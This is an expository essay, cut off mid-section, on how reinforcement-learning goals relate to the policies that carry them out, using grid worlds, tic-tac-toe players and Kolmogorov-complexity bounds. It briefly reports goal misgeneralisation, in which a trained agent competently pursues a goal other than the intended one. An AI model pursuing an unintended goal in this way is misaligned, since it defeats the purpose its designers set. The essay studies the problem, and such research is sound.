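# Goals and policies: how an agent's goal relates to the policy that carries it out, and what behaviour reveals about goals

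## What is a goal, what is a policy, and how do they differ?

A goal is what an agent, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program, is trying to bring about. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, in every situation the agent can meet. For example, if the goal is to get to the station before nine, part of the policy might be to turn left at the church and, if there is a queue at the bridge, go round by the mill.

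Someone who builds an agent usually starts from a goal and wants a policy that serves it, while an observer sees only the policy, or samples of it, and may want to infer the goal. Both tasks are harder than they sound, because many policies can serve the same goal and many goals can fit the same policy. Most of the exact work on the subject takes its terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards.

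### A grid with a target cell

In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom-left cell of a three-by-three grid, and the top-right cell is the target. Each cell is a *state*. In each state the agent has four *actions*: north, south, east and west. A *transition rule* determines what each action leads to. Here, an action moves the agent one cell in the chosen direction, or leaves it where it is if a wall is in the way. Transition rules may involve chance, as when a slippery floor sends the agent sideways one time in ten. The states, the actions and the transition rule together make up the *environment*.

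A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, action or transition, and is the usual way to represent a goal formally. In the grid, a move into the target earns 1, every other move earns 0, and the trip ends at the target. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. An environment with a reward function and a discount factor is a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

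Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the total discounted reward of a path, also known as its return, as

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$. With γ = 0.9, a shortest route across the grid takes four moves, the reward arrives on the fourth, and the return is 0.9³ = 0.729. A route with two wasted moves returns 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If γ were exactly 1, both routes would return 1 and the reward function would be indifferent to dawdling. So the discount factor does some of the work of stating the goal: it turns "get there" into "get there soon".

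A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward from any starting state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard result that every finite process of this kind has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it never randomises. There may well be more than one optimal policy. The grid has eight cells in which the agent must choose among four actions, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 deterministic policies. North and east are equally good in the four cells that lie both below and to the left of the target, and only one action is best in each of the other four. So 2⁴ = 16 deterministic policies are optimal for the same goal.

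An agent that goes east along the bottom row and then north never visits the top-left cell. Its policy could be to walk into the wall there for ever, and the agent would still collect 0.729 from the usual start. Skalse and Abate therefore require an optimal policy to choose well in every state the agent could start from, including those it never reaches from the usual start.

### Planners, good and bad

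Real agents make mistakes, so a theory of goals and policies also has to describe how an agent gets from one to the other. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, do this with a *planner*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases, so two planners can return very different policies for the same goal. One planner returns an optimal policy. Another, the greedy planner, always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which makes it nearly useless in the grid. Only the two cells next to the target offer any immediate reward. In the other six, all four actions have an immediate reward of zero, so the greedy planner has no basis for choosing among them.

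A gentler departure from perfect rationality is the *soft-optimal policy*, which takes better actions with exponentially higher probability. To write it down one needs the quantity $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally ever after. Then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

β is the *rationality parameter*. In the cell just west of the target, going east has a $Q^*$ of 1. Going north hits the wall and wastes a step, so it has 0.9. Going south or west takes the agent a step further from the target, so each has 0.81. At β = 0 the agent picks each action a quarter of the time. At β = 10 it goes east about 60 per cent of the time and hits the wall about 22 per cent. At β = 50 it goes east more than 99 per cent of the time.

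*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) describes this exponential form as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. Under this model, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of which other actions are available. At β = 10, east is $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely as north, and this ratio would stay the same if a fifth action were added.

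There is a second version in common use, and the two are easy to mix up. The formula above assumes, when it values an action, that the agent will act perfectly from the next step on. Many authors instead put a "soft" value in place of $Q^*$:

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \frac{\gamma}{\beta} \log \sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^{\text{soft}}(s',a'))\right].$$

An agent with this policy maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of keeping options open. He also proves that, for this version, the agent's actual reward never falls as β rises. Skalse and Abate treat the two versions as separate models of behaviour, since an observer who assumes the wrong one may infer the wrong reward.

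### How long is a policy?

Asking whether simple goals go with simple policies requires a measure of simplicity. The most general measure is *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, regardless of how long the program takes to run.

The string "01" repeated a thousand times has 2,000 characters, but a one-line program can print it, so its description length is small. If a string instead records 2,000 coin tosses, with 0 for heads and 1 for tails, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

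Description length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that switching between two languages changes all lengths by at most a constant, but that the constant can be arbitrarily large, and a contrived language could give any chosen object a one-character name. Claims about description length therefore tacitly assume a reasonable language, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

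The measure applies to policies because a deterministic policy is a string, with one action for each state. If we read the grid from the bottom row upwards, the policy "go east until the wall, then north" is the string EENEENEE. On a grid of a thousand cells by a thousand, the same rule produces 999,999 letters but is no harder to state. A policy that assigns a random letter to each of those cells takes about two million bits to describe. Reward functions vary in the same way. "1 for entering the top-right corner, otherwise 0" is short on a grid of any size, while a table with an unrelated random number for every cell gets longer as the grid grows.

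### Two players of noughts and crosses

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One uses the board and the rules to run the minimax algorithm. It follows every line of play to the end, assumes that the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. If the table contained the moves that minimax would have chosen, nobody could tell which program was which by watching them play.

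If the winning condition is reversed, so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax player searches again under the new rule and still plays perfectly. The table still prescribes the old moves, which lead towards three in a row and so lose the game. Shah argues that crediting an agent with a goal means predicting what it will do in circumstances nobody has yet seen it in. Saying that the agent is trying to win correctly predicts the minimax player's moves after the change, but not the table's. Shah doubts that playing exactly the moves in the table should count as the table's goal, because it is so odd and complicated, though he admits that he has no theory of where to draw the line.

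The table's lack of any reference to the rules matters more than its size. Shah imagines a giant table, but Lomont (2024), in *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*, found that 22 entries are enough for a program that never loses. Whether the two players have the same policy depends on what counts as a situation. They have the same policy if a situation is a board position under the ordinary rules, but different policies if a situation also includes the rules. Those policies agree whenever the ordinary rules apply, so an observer who has watched only ordinary games has seen only situations in which they agree.

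### Whose goal?

In a discussion under Shah's post, a reader objected that somebody must have pursued a goal in making the table. The reply was that this is true, but the goal need not be inside the program. Both the objection and the reply depend on what "the agent's goal" means, and people use that phrase for at least three things.

The *designer's goal* is the goal the builder had in mind, which in reinforcement learning means the reward function used in training. Usually, the training procedure uses the reward to adjust the policy, and the policy chooses actions without using the reward. A policy can therefore receive high reward without containing any description of what the reward is for.

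An *internally represented goal* is a part of the agent's workings that encodes an outcome and that the agent uses to choose its actions. The minimax player has one, in the code that checks who has won, and the lookup table has none. It is much harder to tell whether a trained neural network has one, because its workings are millions or billions of numbers that no one wrote by hand.

The *attributed goal* is the one an observer ascribes to the agent to make sense of its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that such ascriptions are justified when they help to predict what a system does. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right, and walks towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Suppose that cheese is worth +1 to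 the mouse and no cheese −1. A soft-optimal policy with rationality β = log 2 then gives walking towards the cheese a weight of 2 and walking away a weight of ½, or probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. The goal of getting cheese, combined with this level of rationality, fits the mouse's behaviour exactly, and an observer can attribute both without examining the mouse's internal workings.

The three senses of "goal" can differ for the same system. The maker of the table wanted it to win, the table represents no goal, and until the rules changed, a spectator would have said that it was trying to win. Langosco and colleagues (2021) describe a less artificial case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent was trained to reach a coin that always lay in the same place, and when the coin was moved, the agent could still competently go to the wrong spot. They use the term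 *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. By "goal" they mean goal-directed behaviour, which is close to the attributed sense, and their finding alone does not establish what the agent represented internally.

The literature is easy to misread partly because "reward function", written $R$, can mean three different things. It can be the table of numbers a designer wrote down, a quantity the agent computes, or the result of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

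### Three claims about complexity

How complex goals relate to complex policies is the subject of a footnote by StefanHex and Julian_R (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a post on the forum LessWrong that grew out of a conversation at a summer school on AI alignment. (StefanHex is the interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim.) The post asks which of the many goals that fit an agent's training behaviour the agent will adopt, and its authors suspect that it will be the simplest, on the strength of an argument about the space of network parameters. The footnote concedes that this argument slides between goals and policies, and offers an intuition to connect them:

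- "simple goals generally allow for simple policies", for example a policy encoded as an instruction to do whatever maximises the goal;
- the same simple goal can also have more complex policies that fulfil it;
- "complex goals only have complex policies".

Both authors present these claims as guesses. They had no time to run experiments and invited others to try. Some of the claims are easier to refute than others. The first is qualified by "generally", so some exceptions would not refute it. Examples would be enough to establish the claim about additional complex policies. The last claim is universal, so a single complex goal with a simple policy would refute it.

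"Complexity" and "fulfil" need more precise definitions before anyone can test the post's claims. The post measures complexity by the number of network parameters needed to encode something, which can differ enormously from description length. A short program that searches every line of play in chess defines a perfect policy, though no existing computer could finish running it. A network that chooses its moves immediately has to store, in some form, much of what the search would find. So the same policy may be simple by description length but complex by parameter count. "Fulfil" is also vague. An optimal policy fulfils a goal in the strictest sense, but the agents in *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* only had to do well in training, and many more policies meet that standard.

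## Does a simple goal admit only simple policies?

Suppose that complexity means description length, and that a policy fulfils a goal only if it is optimal for that goal. We can then give a short proof of the footnote's first claim, that simple goals generally allow for simple policies, by constructing a program that prints an optimal policy. The program has three parts: a description of the environment, a description of the goal (the reward function and the discount factor), and a planner that computes the policy from these two descriptions.

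The planner can be crude. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so the planner can run through them in alphabetical order, calculate the return of each from every state, and print the first one that no other policy beats anywhere. As long as the rewards, probabilities and discount factor are ordinary fractions, the calculation is exact. Two equally good policies then come out exactly equal, and alphabetical order decides between them. If $E$ is the environment, $R$ the goal and $P$ the planner, the description length $K$ of the resulting policy satisfies

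$$K(\pi^*) \le K(E) + K(R) + K(P) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the few instructions that join the parts together. One planner serves every finite problem, so $K(P)$ is a constant too, and a modest one, since the code fits on a page.

The bound is a case of a general rule, written as $K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$ by Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Applying a function to an object increases its description length by at most the description length of the function, plus a constant. In this case, the object is the goal and the environment, and the function is the planner. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, proves a version for agents that act for a fixed number of steps, with an extra term for stating that number. He calls the result "very loose".

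A simple goal does not guarantee a simple optimal policy, because the bound also depends on the environment. Suppose a corridor has a thousand pairs of doors, one after another, and a coin toss has decided which door of each pair leads on and which leads to a dead end. The goal of reaching the far end takes one line to state, but every optimal policy contains the thousand correct choices, so it almost certainly takes about a thousand bits to describe. If the agent has a map, and the map counts as part of the situation, then "find a route on the map and follow it" is a short policy that works for any such corridor.

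The bound also holds in only one direction, since a complex environment can have a simple best policy. Hernández-Orallo imagines an environment that produces an incompressible stream of symbols and gives the most reward for copying each one. However complex this environment is, its best policy can be written in one line.

### A hundred free choices

The proof yields one simple optimal policy and doesn't cover the others. On an open 11-by-11 grid with the target in the top-right corner, the agent has to choose an action in 120 cells. As on the smaller grid, north and east tie wherever the target is both above and to the right, which is true of 100 cells. The other 20 have a single best action, so the goal has 2¹⁰⁰ optimal deterministic policies, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

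Hardly any of the optimal policies are simple. Fewer than 2⁹⁰ programs are shorter than 90 bits, so fewer than one optimal policy in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 has a description that short. A typical optimal policy looks like the record of 100 coin tosses, but it performs as well as a simple one. From the bottom-left corner, the agent reaches the target in 20 moves and collects a discounted reward of 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135, under any of the 2¹⁰⁰ optimal policies.

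Ninety bits is about eleven characters of text, and in most programming languages even "north until the wall, then east" takes more than that. On a grid this small, the choice of language can outweigh the difference in length between the tidy policy and the patchwork. On a grid of 1,001 by 1,001 cells, the difference is too large for that. The tidy rule is barely longer, but there are a million free choices, and more than 999 in every 1,000 optimal policies need at least 999,990 bits, or about 125 kilobytes.

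There is a ceiling as well. A program can list all the optimal policies in alphabetical order and print the one at a given place in the list. If the list has $N$ entries, stating the place takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so every optimal policy satisfies

$$K(\pi) \le K(E) + K(R) + \log_2 N + c.$$

Any complexity an optimal policy has beyond that of its goal and environment therefore comes from how it breaks ties. The footnote's second claim, that a simple goal can also have more complex policies, is true of any simple goal with enough ties, but not of one with a single optimal policy.

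### Cells the agent never visits, and play that is good enough

The count so far includes only policies that choose well in every cell, even those the agent never visits. Training and testing usually don't require this. An agent that goes east along the bottom row and then north visits 20 cells before the target and never enters the other 100. If only the return from the usual start matters, the policy may prescribe any of the four actions in each unvisited cell, which gives 4¹⁰⁰ = 2²⁰⁰ policies with a perfect score. A typical one takes about 200 bits to describe, twice as many as a typical policy that is optimal everywhere. A slippery floor would remove this freedom, because the agent would sometimes slide into the other cells and have to act there.

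Even without ties, a goal can admit a huge number of policies if slightly imperfect play is acceptable. If the grid also gives a bonus of 0.001 for every move up a row, the only optimal policy is to go north to the top and then east, because discounting makes an early bonus worth more than a late one. Yet each of the 2¹⁰⁰ policies that were optimal before still earns within 3 per cent of the maximum from every cell. In general, if an agent always takes an action whose $Q^*$ is within δ of the best, its return falls short of the optimum by at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 10δ when γ = 0.9.

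However, imperfect play can be simple. AI safety researchers have proposed a design called a *quantilizer* for agents that should not fully optimize a goal that may be misstated. In its simplest form, it ranks the available options by value and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of them. With $q$ = ½ on the original grid, the top half of the four actions is north and east in every cell, even in edge cells where one of them runs into a wall, so the whole policy is to toss a coin between north and east. From the far corner it earns about 0.098 on average, against 0.135 for an optimal policy, because the agent wastes moves once it reaches an edge.

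A quantilizer is about as simple as the optimiser it replaces, because changing "take the best" to "take one of the top $q$" adds little more than a number to the program. The coin tosses do not count towards the program's length, since it only has to output the probabilities. But if somebody tossed the coin once for each of the 100 interior cells and made the agent follow a list of the results, that list would almost certainly be one of the long policies counted above.

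### The simplest best policy

Because a goal's optimal policies can differ so much in length, it is useful to have a name for the shortest. Hernández-Orallo uses it to measure how difficult an environment is. His *best-policy difficulty* is

$$\hbar(\mu) = \min_{\pi:\, R(\pi) = R_{\max}(\mu)} K(\pi),$$

the description length of the simplest policy that earns the highest possible reward in μ, where μ stands for an environment with its rewards included. The footnote's first claim is about this minimum, and its second claim is about everything above it.

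Hernández-Orallo does not think the minimum alone is a good measure of difficulty. In a hypothetical plot he uses as an illustration, the best policy has complexity 30, while another earns almost as much reward at complexity 14. Most people would call that environment easier than the figure of 30 suggests. He therefore looks at how reward varies with complexity across a population of policies.

His test case is the elementary cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which one of 256 fixed rules sets each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. He put rewarded agents into rows governed by four of these rules, and compared 2,000 policies and then 10,000. The upper bound did not help distinguish the four environments, because programming any one of them takes at least a few thousand bits, and switching rules changes that by at most $\log_2 256$ =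 8 bits. His difficulty score, based on how readily a search biased towards short policies finds a good one, still ranged from 4.88 for rule 184 to 8.90 for rule 110.

These scores depended heavily on how close to the best a policy had to come. When he accepted any policy that got at least three-quarters of the way from the average reward to the best, the score for rule 110 dropped from 8.90 to 3.10. In the larger sample, the same change lowered it only from 12.42 to 8.87, presumably because the extra policies included better ones, which raised the reward a policy needed to qualify. The accuracy of an estimate of best-policy difficulty therefore depends on how thorough the search for policies was.

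Stefansson and Johansson (2021), in *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, turn the idea into a planning method. They look for "simple optimal policies", and they count only the complexity of the actions the agent takes, not what the policy prescribes in states the agent never visits. Their planner maximises total reward minus β times the description length of the action sequence (this β is unrelated to the rationality parameter). If β is small enough, the planner always puts reward first and uses simplicity only to break ties.

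The penalty rules out the standard method, dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end and splits a plan's value into a part for the next action and a part for the rest. Stefansson and Johansson prove that description length does not split this way. Intuitively, whether another step east makes a plan more complex depends on the pattern of all the other steps. Their first algorithm therefore uses dynamic programming only to find every action that is optimal when complexity is ignored. It then searches among the optimal sequences, always extending the simplest one found so far.

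They tried it on a robot crossing an empty square room to the opposite corner. For a room of 60 by 60 cells, they estimated about 10³⁶ optimal action sequences, though an exact count of the shortest routes gives about 2.4 × 10³⁴. The search examined about a million partial sequences before finding its first simple sequence. The routes it chose also look simple to a person, with long runs in one direction or a regular staircase of alternating steps.

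The description lengths given for these routes are less reliable. No program can compute description length exactly, so the algorithm estimates it. The estimates were about 47 for some 18-move routes in a small room, but under 40 for some 38-move routes in a larger one. The longer routes might really be simpler, but Stefansson and Johansson acknowledge that the estimation method may cause such oddities.

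The paper's second algorithm divides the plan into stages of twelve moves and caps the complexity of each stage. Under the strictest cap, the robot could only repeat a single action throughout a stage. When the target was in the middle of the room, the robot could never reach it from some starting points. A slightly looser cap let it reach the target by a detour along the upper wall. Each stage of this route was simple, but its overall shape was rather complicated. Requiring simplicity can therefore prevent an agent from reaching its goal, and capping the complexity of each stage does not guarantee a simple plan.

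### What the bound leaves out

The upper bound is a misleading guide to real agents because it ignores computing time. The crude planner from the proof would have to go through 4¹²⁰ policies (about 10⁷²) on the 11 by 11 grid. Much faster planners exist for grids, but nobody knows a fast way to compute perfect play in chess.

For a chess program that learns by playing against itself, "the complexity of the agent" could mean any of three sizes, given here in round numbers chosen for illustration. The code that tests for checkmate, which is most of the goal, takes 100 bytes. The code that trains the network takes 50,000 bytes. The trained network has a billion parameters and, at one byte each, takes a billion bytes to store.

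Measured by description length, the policy's complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes, because a program that trains the network and then prints the network's moves is a description of the policy, even if it runs for a year. The training has to be repeatable, with its random numbers generated from a short seed. By this measure, a perfect player is probably less complex than a merely strong one, since an exhaustive search fits into a few thousand bytes.

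Finzi and colleagues regard this as a defect in the measure. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess without learning from human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are short, yet the trained network contains megabytes of information. Classical information theory implies that AlphaZero learned next to nothing, because a short program generated everything in its network. Finzi and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption that an observer has unlimited time to compute.

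One remedy is to charge for time. Leonid Levin's measure, known as Kt, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p} \left\{ \ell(p) + \log_2 t(p) \right\},$$

where $p$ ranges over the programs that output $x$, $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits and $t(p)$ is the number of steps it takes. Every doubling of the running time costs one bit. A *speed prior* uses the same exchange rate to assign probabilities. In a simple version, a program's weight is $2^{-\ell(p)}$ divided by its running time, so slow programs count for less.

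Hernández-Orallo observes that an upper bound of this kind no longer holds under a measure such as Levin's. In chess, for example, knowing the rules does not make it easy to compute the best moves. He is discussing sequences of actions, but the point applies equally to policies. Planning time grows with the environment, so no fixed constant can cover the logarithm of that time, which Levin's measure includes.

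Even so, running time adds little to Levin's measure. A year of training at 10¹⁵ operations per second takes about 3 × 10²² operations, which adds 75 bits to a program of 400,000 bits. An exhaustive search of 10¹²⁰ steps, a number often given as a rough count of possible chess games, adds about 400 bits, or 50 bytes, so perfect chess is still simple by this measure. A speed prior also strongly favours the impractically slow search over a program that stores the network byte by byte, because it divides the search's weight by 10¹²⁰ and the stored network's weight by 2 to the power of eight billion.

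A strict deadline has a much greater effect. If the program has to produce each move within a second of being switched on, it can't search exhaustively or train for a year first, so it has to come with the results already stored. Nobody knows how short such a program could be and still play strong chess, but there is no longer any reason to expect 50,000 bytes to be enough.

Finzi and colleagues demonstrate this trade-off between length and time in a small experiment. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict a row of cells after many steps of a simple elementary cellular automaton, rule 54. A network with enough computing power can apply the rule over and over, but networks that had to predict the final row directly could not. The researchers estimate that these networks absorbed more information as the computing budget grew, probably about the patterns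 that travel along the row and collide. Beyond a certain budget, networks that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better, and the amount of information in the best model dropped sharply. The experiment concerns prediction, not action, and the researchers expect such a drop to be rare with natural data, but it clearly shows that a simple process can look complex to a system that has no time to run it.

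### When the policy has to fit in a network

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* counts parameters, which is similar to setting a time limit, because a network that answers in a single pass can do only an amount of work roughly proportional to its size. The imaginary chess network has a billion parameters, but a smaller network might play the same moves, so a billion is only an upper limit on the number needed. A network's size also doesn't show how much it has learned. Finzi and colleagues warn that counting stored weights can greatly overstate the information in them, especially when a large model has had little training data.

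The second claim still holds under the new measure, because the counting argument also applies to parameters. A network of fixed design with $m$ one-byte parameters can produce at most $2^{8m}$ policies, one for each combination of parameter values. On the 1,001 by 1,001 grid, almost every optimal policy therefore needs close to 125,000 parameters or more, although the tidy policy needs only a few.

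There is stronger evidence against the first claim. In *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, Allender, Arora and colleagues construct a family of environments that have short descriptions but whose good policies are almost certainly too big to write down as networks. In each environment, the agent plays an adviser trying to get a simple machine, which can toss coins, to accept that some statement is true. The machine sends questions, and the agent answers one bit at a time. The reward depends on a single bit that records whether the machine has accepted.

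The proof relies on a known theorem that conversations of this kind can settle any problem a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If a small circuit (a fixed arrangement of logic gates) could play the adviser well, then small circuits could settle all those problems too, by running the conversation with that circuit as adviser. Complexity theorists widely believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

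Circuits can simulate the usual kinds of neural network with little increase in size, so the result covers networks as well. Allender and colleagues show that, if the standard belief is correct, small circuits cannot guarantee even a modest fraction of the best possible reward. The upper bound on description length still holds in these environments, because a short program can search through every possible conversation, though it takes far too long to run. So the same goal has an optimal policy that is simple by description length, but very likely none that is simple by parameter count.

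Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, find a similar gap in tasks built around 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Checking a proposed choice is easy, so a small, shallow network can represent both the environment and the reward. But acting optimally means solving 3-SAT, and under standard assumptions no network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable size can do that for every formula.

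For a second class of problems, Feng and Zhong show that small networks can represent the environment, the reward and the optimal policy, though calculating how much reward that policy will earn is still hard. Measured by parameter count, a simple goal in a simple environment therefore sometimes has a simple policy, but not always. No theorem establishes which case is typical of the tasks on which people train networks, so the word "generally" in the footnote's first claim remains a guess about those tasks.

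## Can a complex goal have a simple policy?

The footnote's third claim, that "complex goals only have complex policies", is universal, so one counterexample refutes it. In one example, an environment has 1,000 states, with two actions in each, left and right. Left gives no reward. Right gives a reward between 0.5 and 1, set once for each state, independently and at random. Both actions lead to the same next state.

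If the amounts run to ten decimal places, each takes about 32 bits to write down. Because the amounts are random, almost certainly no program much shorter than 32,000 bits can print the whole table. Yet the only optimal policy, whatever the discount factor, is "always go right". The agent's choice affects only the immediate payment, not where it goes next, and right pays at least 0.5 more than left.

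The exception also holds if complexity means parameter count, as it does in the footnote. A network that ignores its input can carry out this policy with one or two parameters, while a network that stored the payments would need about a thousand.

In Hernández-Orallo's task of copying an incompressible stream, the stream is complex, but the goal, a point for each correct copy, is as simple as the best policy. So the task is not a second exception, though it looks like one.

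The copying task also shows why he measures policies rather than sequences of actions. The copier's actions are as incompressible as the stream, but its policy fits on one line. An agent that had memorised the stream would perform the same actions with a far longer policy.

One objection to the example of random rewards is that nearly all their digits don't affect the agent's behaviour. The agent would behave in exactly the same way if the reward for going right were 1 everywhere. A fairer test of the claim would ask how complex the *simplest* goal behind a given policy has to be.

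### Paying an agent for what it already does

For any deterministic policy π, Armstrong and Mindermann define a reward function that pays the agent for doing what π does:

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A program for this reward function needs a program for π and a few instructions to compare the two actions, so $R_\pi$ has about as short a description as π. $R_\pi$ also makes π the only optimal policy. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always follows π gets a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. An agent that departs from π loses 1 at that step and cannot recover it later, because no step gives a reward above 1.

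This needs a small change if the trip can end, as it does in the grid. There, an agent one step from the target would receive 1 by finishing, but 1.71 by stepping away first and then following π for two moves. A reward of 0 for following π and −1 for departing from it removes the incentive to delay finishing, and π is again the only optimal policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann use $R_\pi$ to study agents of unknown rationality. We can also combine it with the upper bound on the complexity of optimal policies to answer the question about the simplest goal. This combination is an inference from published results, not a theorem in either source.

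Suppose that the environment $E$ is known, and write $K(x \mid E)$ for the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when it has a description of $E$ to work from. If some goal $R$ makes π the only optimal policy, then the crude planner, given $E$ and $R$, can only print π. So π is at most a constant longer than $R$. In the other direction, $R_\pi$ is one goal that singles out π, and it is at most a constant longer than π. Together,

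$$K(\pi \mid E) - c_1 \;\le\; \min_{R} K(R \mid E) \;\le\; K(\pi \mid E) + c_2,$$

where the minimum covers every goal for which π is uniquely optimal. The constant $c_1$ is roughly the length of the planner, and $c_2$ the length of the instructions that turn π into $R_\pi$.

So in one known environment, the simplest goal that singles out a policy is as complex as the policy, give or take a constant. The third claim becomes true if we replace each goal with the simplest goal that has the same unique optimal policy. In the left-right environment, this replaces the 32,000-bit table with "1 for right, 0 for left", which is as simple as the policy. But this may make the claim nearly trivial, since the new goal could be little more than the policy in another notation.

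If a goal has more than one optimal policy, the lower limit on the goal's complexity disappears. When every reward is zero, for example, every policy is optimal, including a table of random actions that takes two million bits to write down. But an optimal policy can be only about $\log_2 N$ bits more complex than the goal, where $N$ is the number of optimal policies, because that many bits are enough to specify one of them. On the 11-by-11 grid, this difference is at most about 100 bits for the goal of reaching the corner. Under zero reward, where all $4^{120}$ policies are optimal, it is at most about 240 bits, enough for a complete table of actions.

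### Does naming a goal save anything?

In a single known environment, a goal's description can be shorter than that of a policy it singles out by at most the length of the planner, which is the same for every problem. Measured by description length, then, the common view in inverse reinforcement learning that a reward function is usually a much more succinct description of a task than a policy is wrong for such policies. Armstrong and Mindermann repeat this view in their introduction.

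The result also bears on a measure of goal-directedness proposed by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, which *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes. For a given goal and set of assumptions about the environment, it takes the description length of the simplest policy that does at least as well as the agent's, and subtracts the description length of the goal and assumptions. The agent's score is the largest difference across all choices of goal and assumptions. So the score is high if a short goal accounts for behaviour that no short policy could match.

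In a finite environment, however, the upper bound guarantees that some optimal policy has a description no longer than those of the goal, the environment and the planner combined, so no agent can score more than a constant. The paper gives an infinite score to AIXI, an idealised agent that plans over every computable environment, but AIXI's policy has an infinite description length because no program can compute it. A policy that a computer can run has a finite description, so it cannot get an infinite score this way.

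People nevertheless find goals much easier to state than policies, partly because of computing time. For example, "checkmate the opponent" is a more useful description of a chess player than a list of moves.

In Feng and Zhong's 3-SAT tasks, the agent sees a logical formula and first chooses whether to give up, which earns 0.5, or to try. If it tries, it sets the variables one at a time and earns 1 if the final values make the formula true and 0 otherwise. The reward is quick to compute, but the right first action depends on whether the formula has a solution, which is hard to tell if the agent has to answer at once.

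Under such a deadline, evaluating the reward "1 for doing what π does" requires a fast program for π. The short rule about the formula describes the agent's task much better. The goal can now be far simpler than the policy, since the upper bound no longer rules this out.

The goal's advantage in length disappears again if its complexity includes the computation needed for planning. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count the time it takes to get from the goal to the actions, and find that $R_\pi$ still does about as well as any alternative. A greedy planner would have to run π once for each available action to see which one gets a reward of 1, so they use a planner that recognises the code of such a reward and runs π just once. A goal may therefore be much shorter to state than a fast policy, but whoever receives it still has to do the planning.

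### Goals about outcomes

$R_\pi$ seems like cheating because it rewards actions regardless of their outcomes. One response is to allow only goals about outcomes. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses such rewards, which depend only on the state the agent arrives in. In the left-right environment, both actions lead to the same state, so no reward of this kind can single out "always go right".

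The restriction also rules out most policies on an ordinary grid. If the floor isn't slippery, entering a given cell is worth the same from every side. Two cells that touch diagonally share two neighbours. Suppose a policy moves from the first cell to one of these neighbours, and from the second cell to the other. The first move requires one neighbour to be worth more, and the second requires the opposite, so no goal about outcomes can make this policy uniquely optimal.

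Such clashes are common among random policies. A two-by-two block contains two diagonal pairs, and each pair clashes with probability 1/8, so the block has no clash with probability 49/64. The 11-by-11 grid has room for 25 separate blocks that avoid the target, so at most about one policy in 800 has no clash in any of them. The true share is smaller, because this count ignores overlapping blocks. On the 1,001-by-1,001 grid, hardly any policy avoids clashes.

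If only some goals are allowed, learning that an agent has a goal is informative, because most of the policies it could have had do not fit any allowed goal. The restriction does not make the shortest goal for a policy any shorter, because the upper bound still applies and a goal that singles out a policy can't be much simpler than the policy.

### One goal, many environments

The larger saving comes from using the same goal in more than one environment. Suppose that each of the 1,000 random amounts now belongs to a different state, and the agent collects it by arriving there. Each environment has 500 crossroads, where the agent collects nothing. At each crossroads the agent chooses between two of the states, and it then moves on to the same next crossroads whichever it chose. Every state appears at exactly one crossroads, but the pairings differ between environments.

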